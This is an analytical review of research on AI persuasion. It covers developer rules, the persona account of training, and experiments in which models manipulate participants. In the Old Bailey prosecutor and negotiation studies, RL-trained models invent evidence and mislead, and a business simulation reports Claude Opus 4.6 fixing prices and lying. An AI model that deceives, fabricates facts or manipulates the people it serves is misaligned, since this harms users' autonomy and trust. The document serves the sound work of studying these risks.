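Language models are well suited to learning this kind of conditional behaviour. To predict text, a model has to write a prosecutor's closing speech differently from an encyclopaedia entry, and it can improve at the speech without getting worse at the entry. Models also respond sharply to context. In the ebook experiment, people chose sponsored books more than twice as often when the operator told the same models to persuade.

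The content of the training examples also matters. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 requests for one-sided op-eds. In every example, a user asks for an argument and gets a good one, and nobody deceives the user. If the model carries anything over to other conversations, it may be the habit of doing what the user asked.

Separating a model's roles protects users only if the model can tell which role it is in, and if what it learns in one role does not change how it behaves in the others.

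### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's are in its constitution for Claude, and it published a rewritten version on 21 January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes the new version as a move away from training the model to follow a simple list.

The constitution's honesty rules cover "sincere assertions", claims that a speaker makes in their own voice as true. In a performative assertion, speaker and listener both understand that the speaker isn't giving their own view, as when a student argues an assigned side in a debate. A persuasive essay that a user requests is performative, so Claude isn't lying even if it disagrees with all of it.

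The constitution's rules on manipulation apply to Claude's own attempts to influence people. Claude should rely on evidence and sound argument, and appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is "accurate and relevant". That would allow the doctor's remark that the smoker's children are frightened, provided it is true. The constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Whether Claude should help a user persuade somebody else is a separate question, which depends mostly on the harm that help could do.

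Claude takes instructions from what the constitution calls its principals, which The Decoder lists as Anthropic, operators and users. The other side in a negotiation is not a principal, so Claude doesn't have to represent their interests, but it should still be honest and considerate towards them.

Read strictly, this forbids some statements that negotiation training can reward. An AI buyer with a $50 budget that tells a seller "I can only do $35" is saying something false that the seller may believe. You could call the bluff performative, since hagglers expect bluffs, but only if both sides understand that, and a shopkeeper dealing with an AI agent for the first time may not. "I'd like to pay $35" is true and might work nearly as well. If the reward depends only on the final price, both sentences get the same reward when they lead to the same price.

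OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose latest version is dated 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as guidance for situations that a model's instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the new version means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". A third value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, which could cover a seller as well as a user.

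Some earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec dealt with persuasion more directly. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI told its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, also lists a rule in that version against the targeted manipulation of political views. Under that rule, a model could write a general case for a candidate, but not one designed to exploit a particular group's fears. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dated 27 October, commits the whole company not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy.

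Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. This is a weakness for persuasion, where most problems arise in cases like selective emphasis and apt appeals to fear.

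### Do models follow the rules?

An obvious objection is that a model may not follow its written rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target and doesn't claim that models already meet it. When OpenAI released the October 2026 version, it said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to a Reuters story carried in 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

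*SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models from six developers followed a developer's written rules. One model answered test prompts, and a second judged the answers against the rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's rules. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's, and did worse on some important ones, including avoiding political manipulation. For these scores, the judge came from the same company as the model it judged, which may have made it lenient. Both models are now old, and Anthropic has since replaced the rules used to test Claude.

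Defenders of role separation can accept these results, since they need only claim that models can learn the distinction, and written rules give developers something to train towards. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained Claude on documents about the constitution. But this defence works only if developers do that training well, because a model that followed a rule four times in five would still leave many users exposed to manipulation.

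### A character that can play parts

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah offer an explanation of why a model would learn to "argue when asked" and not simply to "win people over". They don't claim to have invented the idea, and they present it as a useful way to predict what models do.

A model first learns by predicting text. To predict what comes next in a novel or a forum argument, it has to simulate the people involved, including their goals and personalities. Later training picks out one of these characters, called the Assistant, and refines it. Each training example serves as evidence about who the Assistant is, so training on a reply to a request makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would reply that way.

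The same words can teach different lessons in different contexts. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying, who learns to bully, with a child praised for playing a bully in a school play, who learns to act. They see the same pattern in experiments where training models on insecure code made them misbehave broadly, unless the training prompts had asked for insecure code.

On the character account, an op-ed written on request is harmless, because honest speechwriters and debate coaches produce one-sided arguments all the time. But a sales message with an invented deadline that the customer believes is the kind of thing a dishonest person writes, so rewarding it should make the Assistant more dishonest in general. The account therefore suggests that training a model on essay writing and openly assigned debate is fairly safe, but rewarding it for making sales or deals by any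 means is not.

Marks and colleagues give a similar warning about secrets. If an operator wants its instructions kept confidential, a developer could train the model to say that it can't reveal them or that it doesn't know of any. Both replies keep the secret, but the researchers predict that training on the second would make the character more willing to lie. By the same reasoning, a negotiating agent should learn to decline to discuss its budget rather than state a false one.

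Researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that appear when a model reads about people being secretive or flattering. Amplifying those patterns makes the Assistant secretive or flattering too. One such pattern, for an "evil" personality, breaks down into narrower ones, including one for psychological manipulation. Researchers could therefore check how persuasion training affects the manipulation pattern. If essay training left it unchanged and outcome-only sales training strengthened it, the character account would have passed a fairly demanding test.

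Some cases are difficult for the view that a model can keep its roles apart. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. It may have been playing a ruthless trader, as the instructions seemed to invite, or its underlying character may really lie when there is money to be made. To tell which, we would need to know whether it also lied to the owner it was working for.

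Another experiment shows a model's preference in one role affecting what it writes in another. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was flipping a coin. On heads, the user would ask the model an easy probability question, and on tails, the user would ask it to help poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before its assistant training usually gave each result about even odds.

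The model was writing the user's words here, so the Assistant's preferences should not have affected them. They did, and although the effect was harmless, it is a counterexample to the idea that training a model in one role leaves its other roles unchanged. A preference for winning arguments might carry over in the same way.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. They discuss the possibility that training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might switch to whichever character holds a user's attention, even if none of the characters wants that. Similarly, a model rewarded for changing minds might play a warm friend for one listener and a stern expert for another. The choice between characters could be manipulative even if each character were sincere.

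They also expect that much larger amounts of later training could make models less like characters, although they saw no clear sign of this during 2025. This matters because developers are adding this sort of training.

### Testing Gemini 3 Pro with and without manipulative instructions

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, published in March 2026, is a useful test of how much a model's methods depend on its instructions. It consisted of nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India.

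Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either read information cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five rounds, and gave their view again. Afterwards, they made choices that seemed to have real stakes, such as whether to sign a petition, invest a bonus in a fund, or give up some of it for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the funds and supplements.

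Another language model searched the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, attacks on other groups, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the researchers told it to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive.

The rate of manipulative cues more than tripled when Gemini was told to manipulate, so its methods clearly depended on context. Even without that instruction, 8.8% of replies, or about one in eleven, contained such cues. If the cues were spread at random, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because cues tend to cluster in the same conversations. Some cues may also have been legitimate, since appeals to fear were among the most common and people can have good reason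 to fear a bad policy.

The study had no condition in which Gemini helped people without a goal of its own, so it can't show how often the model manipulates users in ordinary conversations or whether persuasion training would change that.

The effects on participants were less tidy than the cue counts:

| Subject | AI compared with the cards | Effect of adding manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|
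| Public policy | Both versions changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed more beliefs and led more people to invest their bonus | Strengthened more existing beliefs, but reversed no more |
| Health | The version with only a goal strengthened fewer existing beliefs | Reversed more beliefs |

Particular cues didn't predict success in a consistent direction either. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have started appealing to fear when it was already losing the argument.

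The public policy result is the most troubling for role separation. Gemini used far fewer manipulative cues when it had only a goal, but it influenced people about as much, and they didn't know it had a goal. A model could therefore keep its crude tactics for the roles that call for them and still influence its users in ways they haven't endorsed.

### When the role is unclear

A model can keep its roles apart only if it can tell which one it is in. An app might send it the request "Write a message that convinces Dana to keep her subscription". If a marketing employee sent the request and will edit the draft, the model is ghostwriting. If the app delivers the reply straight to Dana, the model is talking to her. The October 2025 Model Spec says that in such applications the model "has no way of knowing" whether there is a user distinct from the developer.

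One reply is that the model can write something acceptable both as a draft and as a direct reply, such as a true and fair message to Dana. The marketing employee would get a less forceful message, and filling an op-ed with caveats would spoil it, but these drawbacks seem small when the model can't tell who will read its words.

An app can also add messages to a conversation's history and label them as the model's own. A shop could insert a false claim that only two sofas are left, and the customer might then ask the model if that is true. A model that tries to stay consistent would repeat the lie. The October 2025 spec sensibly gives the model's earlier messages no authority, so a model that followed it would have no reason to defend the claim.

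Long conversations cause a different problem. Marks and colleagues describe research in which certain kinds of conversation, including emotional ones, moved models away from the internal state associated with the Assistant, and their behaviour became less like an assistant's. A model can also lose the instructions that set up its role. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software cuts part of it, prioritising the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know. If someone asked for a fierce opponent to practise a debate against, the model could still be playing that opponent 200 messages later, after the software has cut the request.

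OpenAI's October 2026 update added a section on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. Good guidance may help when the model can still see that context, but it can't restore a request that the software has removed. In that case, the developer would have to store the role separately and repeat it to the model.

Keeping roles apart is harder for an agent that haggles for a user and then reports back to her, because it changes roles with all its bluffs still in its context. A developer could have a fresh copy of the model write the report from the full transcript. That copy's job from the start would be to inform the user, and she could check its account against what the seller said.

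## Does persuasive skill come from persuasion training or from general capability?

The third view, contrary to the two cases so far, is that persuasion training is not an important source of persuasive skill. A model that knows a great deal, writes fluently and follows instructions can argue for a policy or ask for a donation without special training in either. If so, a developer who removed every debate, sale and negotiation from training would still end up with a persuasive model, but could shape its disposition to use that skill on users.

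If persuasive skill comes from general capability, models with no added persuasion training should persuade better than skilled people, more capable models should be more persuasive, and training aimed at persuasion should add little.

### Prompted models against expert persuaders

The best evidence that models need no extra training to persuade well comes from the four preregistered experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with a human or an AI persuader, without being told which. The researchers simply instructed models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to persuade with facts and evidence.

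In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows each human group's effect compared with the control group and how much further the AI moved people, both in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
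|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 43 who came back then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point in them. Coaching improved their persuasive effect by about one point, which was not statistically significant.

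No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average of 13.9 points. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed at fundraising with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. These are small sums, and people may be harder to persuade when giving away £50 of their own money.

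The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single conversation may therefore matter less than consulting the same assistant every day, which the researchers did not test.

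### Speed and volume

Much of the AI's lead came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

The limits cut the AI's fact-checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

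The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, to four or five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters did something that counting claims doesn't measure.

Fast writing and broad knowledge don't come from persuasion training. A model also uses them to explain a tax form or plan a holiday, so no developer will remove them. This strongly supports the view that persuasive skill comes with general capability. But limiting length and speed reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, nearly a third, without any change to its training, which counts against the idea that developers can shape only a model's disposition. An assistant that answered contested questions briefly unless the user asked for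 more would probably persuade less, though it would be somewhat less useful to people who wanted the detail.

### Bigger models and better-trained ones

These experiments don't show what made the models so persuasive. The researchers added no persuasion training of their own, but companies disclose little about how they train their leading models, and Wei and colleagues note that this training now includes negotiation and running businesses.

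Hackenburg and colleagues separated the possible causes better in their 2025 study, which covered 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 adults in the UK. They gave open models of very different sizes the same training in ordinary conversation, with no persuasion in it. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added 1.83 points to its persuasive effect. With the companies' own models included, the increase was 1.59 points.

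Persuasive skill grows with general capability when the later training stays the same. Among the companies' own models, where that training varied, size did not reliably predict persuasive skill. The estimated gain per tenfold increase was 0.32 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.9.

The versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024 and March 2025 were the same size, but the newer one moved people's views 3.5 points further. On Hackenburg and colleagues' trend line, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

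GPT-4o's greater persuasiveness may have been an unintended effect of OpenAI training it to give fuller answers, which contain more claims. If so, a developer could make a model substantially more persuasive without training it on any persuasion tasks, and wouldn't know unless it measured persuasiveness before and after training.

Newer models also differ from one another in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people in two experiments. The experiments covered two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first, conversations with the models raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. In the second, in November 2025, each model argued against the participant's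 existing view. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people on its side.

| Model | Overall | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Results varied a lot between issues, so the exact gaps between models in the overall figures are uncertain. But Claude came first and Grok last on both issues, as they broadly had in the first experiment. Gemini 3 came third, although Chen and colleagues cite analysts who called it the biggest jump in general intelligence in more than half a year. This suggests that general ability is a poor guide to which leading model is the most persuasive.

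Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. That may well be true, but their evidence is indirect. They tested the older and newer models in separate experiments with different assignments, and the earlier study in which AI was only as persuasive as campaign advertisements used different participants.

A safety test that uses only one instruction could badly underestimate how persuasive a model can be with another. Telling GPT-5 to rely on information cut its persuasive effect almost in half. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the same instruction was the most successful of the eight tested. It had an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a bare instruction to persuade. GPT-5 was most persuasive when left to choose its own approach, and it often urged people to act, for instance by calling their state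 representative. People changed their minds more in conversations with more of this urging, but GPT-5 may have urged action mostly when they were already being persuaded.

The ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between models. But across the models told to hide their persuasion, the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 28.7% to 50.6%. With only about 80 people per model in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

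Almost all the models in Chen and colleagues' experiments followed their instructions. In the second experiment, the researchers report only one conversation in which a model, Claude, declined to persuade and discussed both sides instead.

### How much targeted training adds

Hackenburg and colleagues' most successful method for making models more persuasive used a reward model, which scored at least 12 candidate replies and picked the best. They built it by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how far a person's opinion would move. They trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved.

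Selecting replies in this way did not change the persuading model. The model could already have written every reply that participants saw, and selection made the more persuasive ones appear more often. In that sense, much of the skill was there before the researchers added anything. A developer can restore the original behaviour by switching off the reward model. Reinforcement learning on the same scores would change the persuading model itself, and that change could then affect its conversations with users.

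Selection helped weak models most. It raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, consistent with the study's headline figure of gains of up to 51% from post-training. The model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The companies' own models gained an average of only 0.63 points. The researchers suspect that heavily trained models write 12 similar candidates, so choosing among them makes little difference. They also think their method understates what selection could do, because all the candidates at each turn followed the same instruction.

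For comparison, giving a model personal information about the listener added 0.43 points on average.

The gains in persuasiveness tended to come with a loss of accuracy:

- Selecting replies lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points in the open models.
- The instruction to use information lowered it from 78% to 62% in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.
- That version's share was also 12.5 points lower than its predecessor's.

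False claims don't seem to explain why these models were persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A model that tries to fit 25 claims into a conversation may run out of accurate ones. Reinforcement learning could be worse for accuracy, since Wei and colleagues found that it greatly increased fabrication.

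People are poor at noticing when a persuader makes false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied. If an assistant became more persuasive but less reliable, its users would probably not notice that it had become less reliable.

#### Reinforcement learning on a small model

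*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* describes a test of reinforcement learning itself. The test builds on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how a speaker can sway a rational listener just by choosing what to reveal.

Suppose an investor thinks each project has a 30% chance of being sound, and she will invest only if the chance is at least 50%. An adviser who wants her to invest designs a test that passes every sound project and three in seven of the unsound ones. The test passes 60% of projects, and half of those are sound, so she invests whenever a project passes. Without lying, the adviser has made her invest twice as often as she would under full disclosure.

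In training, a persuader model with three billion parameters (adjustable numbers) argued for a claim, and a listener model gave its opinion on a scale from 1 to 7. The persuader's reward was how far that opinion moved. The reward included no check on whether the arguments were true.

| Persuader | Average shift after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B after training | 0.38 |
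| Llama-3.3-70B, without this training | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o, without this training | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without this training | 1.27 |

Training closed most of the gap in persuasiveness between the small model and one with more than 20 times as many parameters, but the trained model still had less than a third of DeepSeek-R1's effect. Using a better general model made far more difference than training did. Changing the listener made even more difference. Before any training, the same small persuader moved a different listener model, Mistral-7B, by 1.34 points. All the listeners were models, so these results are weak evidence of how far the trained persuader would move a person.

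#### Successive stages of training

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested small trained models on people. In the study, 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny. All the texts except the neutral ones were tailored to the reader.

The researchers started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that someone had already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused an instruction to write more persuasively, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites, which made it comply. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments and finally used preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of arguments for the same claim and trains it to favour the one that changed more minds.

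On the study's scale, neutral texts changed opinions by an average of 0.056 and the conspiracy-trained model by 0.103. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised the average change to 0.178, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation brought it to 0.185, which was not a significant improvement.

This may not contradict Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues brought no significant gain. They started with working conversational models, while Dalmiere and colleagues started with one that had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites. No participants read texts the model wrote before it learned to imitate those sites, so some of the gain may come from the model relearning how to write a clear argument.

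GPT-4 did no better than the neutral texts, even though the researchers asked it to be persuasive. This result alone would suggest that general capability isn't enough, but it is hard to reconcile with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by about 7 points. The GPT-4 study was also not preregistered, so it is weak grounds for rejecting the larger experiments.

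#### The size of the gain

Targeted training adds less to models that are already good. In the best test on people, it made a small open model about 50% more persuasive, but for leading models it added only roughly 0.6 points to an effect of around 10. A well-chosen instruction added more than that, and the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o was about six times as large. So the models most people use would keep most of their measured persuasive skill without persuasion training.

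The figure for leading models is better read as a lower bound, because none of these studies used reinforcement learning on a leading model and then tested it on people. A company with millions of real conversations or sales to train on might do much better, as Meta's gain from training on advertising clicks suggests.

Persuasion training could still harm users even if it adds little skill, because its effect also depends on how often the model tries to persuade them. Suppose a model shifts a user's opinion by 10 points when it tries, and it tries in 5% of conversations. The average shift is 0.5 points per conversation. If training increases the shift per attempt to 10.6 points, the average rises to 0.53. If training instead doubles the number of attempts, the average rises to 1. If persuasion training endangers users of leading models, it is more likely to do so by changing the models' disposition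 than by increasing their skill.

### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

If persuasive skill grows with general capability and ordinary training, developers need to measure it in every strong model, including those they never trained to persuade. OpenAI used to do this. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models for severe risks, persuasion was one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and biological, nuclear and similar weapons. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion.

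In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will handle the risk through its Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Some critics objected, including Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe, who told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk.

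Written rules and limits on use are reasonable tools if developers can't remove the skill. But they don't measure how persuasive a new model is, so they could miss a jump like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026 because a model was getting better at carrying out cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

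Google DeepMind, by contrast, has added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. A model that reached it would need a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before public release.

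This threshold depends on what a model can do, so it applies regardless of how the model acquired the skill. When Google DeepMind (2026) presented the Gemini experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, it also argued for measuring both how well a model manipulates and how readily it does so, which roughly correspond to skill and disposition.

One gap, however, is that when Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it can consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. If every leading model becomes more persuasive as it improves, that condition will get easier for all of them to meet.

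The framework also classifies manipulation as a misuse risk, so the safeguards it requires are meant to stop people from using the model to manipulate others. Its separate rules on misaligned models cover a model's stealth, its awareness of its own situation and its ability to speed up AI research. They set no threshold for a model that manipulates its own users without being told to.

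## Does rewarding persuasion also teach deceptive methods?

When a model is rewarded only for changing a listener's mind or closing a sale, an invented fact that succeeds gets the same reward as a fair argument that does. In most experiments so far, models trained this way became more deceptive. The increase ranged from a fraction of a percentage point to about five extra fabrications per conversation, and in nearly all of the experiments the listeners were other language models.

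### Training a prosecutor on Old Bailey trials

The most detailed test is the courtroom game by Wei and colleagues, published in October 2026. It uses records of 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so a grader can check the prosecutor's claims against it, whereas in an open debate often nobody knows whether a statistic is real.

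Training works as follows:

1. The model plays the prosecutor and sees the evidence, which the juror can't see. Its instructions are to make a conviction as likely as possible and to be honest about what it presents.
2. It writes an argument of about 500 words. A larger model plays the juror, replies, and gives its probability that the defendant is guilty.
3. After three rounds, the prosecutor earns the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.
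4. Reinforcement learning on this score continues for 100 steps, on 1,121 of the cases.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models with about four and eight billion parameters, and tested them on the other 100 cases. A neutral juror starts at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The results with the stubborn juror were:

| | Before training | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the juror's belief, 4B model | 0.49 | 0.86 |
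| Rise in the juror's belief, 8B model | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per game | About 1 | More than 6 |

Both models came close to the largest possible rise, which is 0.9. After training, the smaller model fabricated something in almost every game against the stubborn juror and in 73% of games against the neutral one.

In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the trial records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

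Fabrication is unusually likely to succeed in this game. The juror is told that the prosecutor may leave things out but that the evidence it does reveal "is always true", and no defence lawyer responds. The juror is therefore more trusting than most buyers and voters, but perhaps no more trusting than a user who asks an assistant for facts.

The number of fabrications is a firmer result than the broader count of bad strategies, which rose by more than 25%. Wei and colleagues list eleven bad strategies, including "belief coercion", which they illustrate with a prosecutor who says the evidence raises the probability of guilt above 90%. That sounds more like overclaiming than coercion. They also class time pressure and creating a sense of shortage as acceptable, although either can be manipulative.

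The language model that played the juror also did the grading. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its judgments on the eleven strategies in 30 transcripts. They were reviewing judgments the model had already made, which may have made them more likely to agree.

### Which methods raised the score

To find out which strategies the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 transcripts of the two models arguing under different instructions. Some cases are easy to win, so any strategy a model used in them would look effective. The researchers therefore removed the average effect of each case, and of each combination of model and instructions, before measuring how strongly each strategy correlated with the juror's final belief.

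Misrepresenting the evidence, telling the juror what to believe and inventing facts were among the strategies most strongly associated with success, and they were also the three that training had increased the most. But logical argument and anchoring (offering an early figure or fact as a reference point) were also associated with larger changes in belief.

The prosecutor could therefore have raised its score by honest means. Wei and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever successful methods are easiest to find. That seems plausible for small models, since inventing a witness takes less skill than building a strong case from a weak list of evidence. The analysis is correlational, though, so it doesn't show how much any one method changed the juror's mind.

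### Did the models know they were making things up?

A model might state something false because it has learned that doing so persuades, or because it has lost track of what is in the evidence. To tell deception from mistakes, the researchers collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked versions of the model from each stage whether the claims were true.

They asked in two ways. In one, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, it was back in the prosecutor's role, and the judge interrupted partway through the conversation with a question it had to answer truthfully.

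Each version of the model recognised later fabrications more easily than earlier ones, so the fabrications had become more blatant. But later versions accepted more of the same false claims than earlier versions did, and every version made more mistakes in the prosecutor's role. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication happens because the model fails to notice that a claim is false.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. It contained only false claims, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" would look the same as one that could no longer tell true claims from false ones. When a model acting as prosecutor vouches in court for a claim it invented, it may also still be able to recognise the claim as false. An inability to spot fabrications is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models trained to recognise them almost perfectly still used bad strategies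 about as often. Whatever the cause, asking a persuasion-trained model whether its claims are true would be a poor safeguard.

### The spread to houses and nutrition

Wei and colleagues also tested the models trained as prosecutors in two settings that were not part of their training. In the first, a seller who knows the truth about five features of a house, such as whether it has a garage, tries to get a buyer to view it. In the second, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to change habits, using some claims that are false, such as that herbal tea boosts energy. Both models fabricated substantially more than they had before training, and the larger one fabricated more than twice as much as it had before.

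A disposition transferred here, since nobody rewarded the models for lying about houses. But in both settings the model's role was still to persuade. The nutritionist role is the closest to an assistant's, because a patient wants help, but its instructions also gave the model someone to convince.

The study therefore shows that deceptive methods carried over from one persuasion task to another, but not that a model trained as a prosecutor would invent facts for a user who asks which foods are good for energy.

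### Bargaining for profit

Researchers were training AI systems to negotiate before large language models existed. An early example is *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) by Lewis and colleagues. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen write in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) that early systems of this kind used small, specialised models and that their developers didn't check them for honesty.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues did check, using a game in which a buyer and a seller each have a price limit. In every round, both send a message and a price at the same time, and if the buyer's bid at least matches the seller's price, they trade midway between the two prices. Suppose a seller will accept $1.00 for a bag of rice and a buyer will pay up to $2.00. A deal at $1.80 gives the seller 80 cents of the $1 gain and the buyer 20 cents. The trained model's reward is its share of that gain, or zero if there is no deal.

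Another model, GPT-5.2, rated how honest each side was about its own limit. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 4 meant helping the other side even to one's own disadvantage.

Leading models misled without extra training. When one side knew both sides' limits and the other didn't, the informed side's average honesty was between 1.0 and 1.3 for all five models tested. The informed side still consistently got the worse price. The uninformed side opened with bolder offers, and the informed side settled too readily.

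The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on profit alone. As a buyer, it moved the price in its favour by 45% of the available gain, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. As a seller, it moved the price by 35% to 47%, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. With one training method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. The model trained only by bargaining over cheap groceries and household goods, but its honesty also fell when it bargained over much more expensive items.

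The extra profit may not have come from lower honesty. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the prices, the trained buyer lost almost all of its advantage, so its messages had mattered. The trained seller still got better prices but closed far fewer deals. In one condition, the share of deals it closed fell from 63% to 2.5%. Its price gains came from aggressive offers, and the messages seem mainly to have stopped buyers from walking away.

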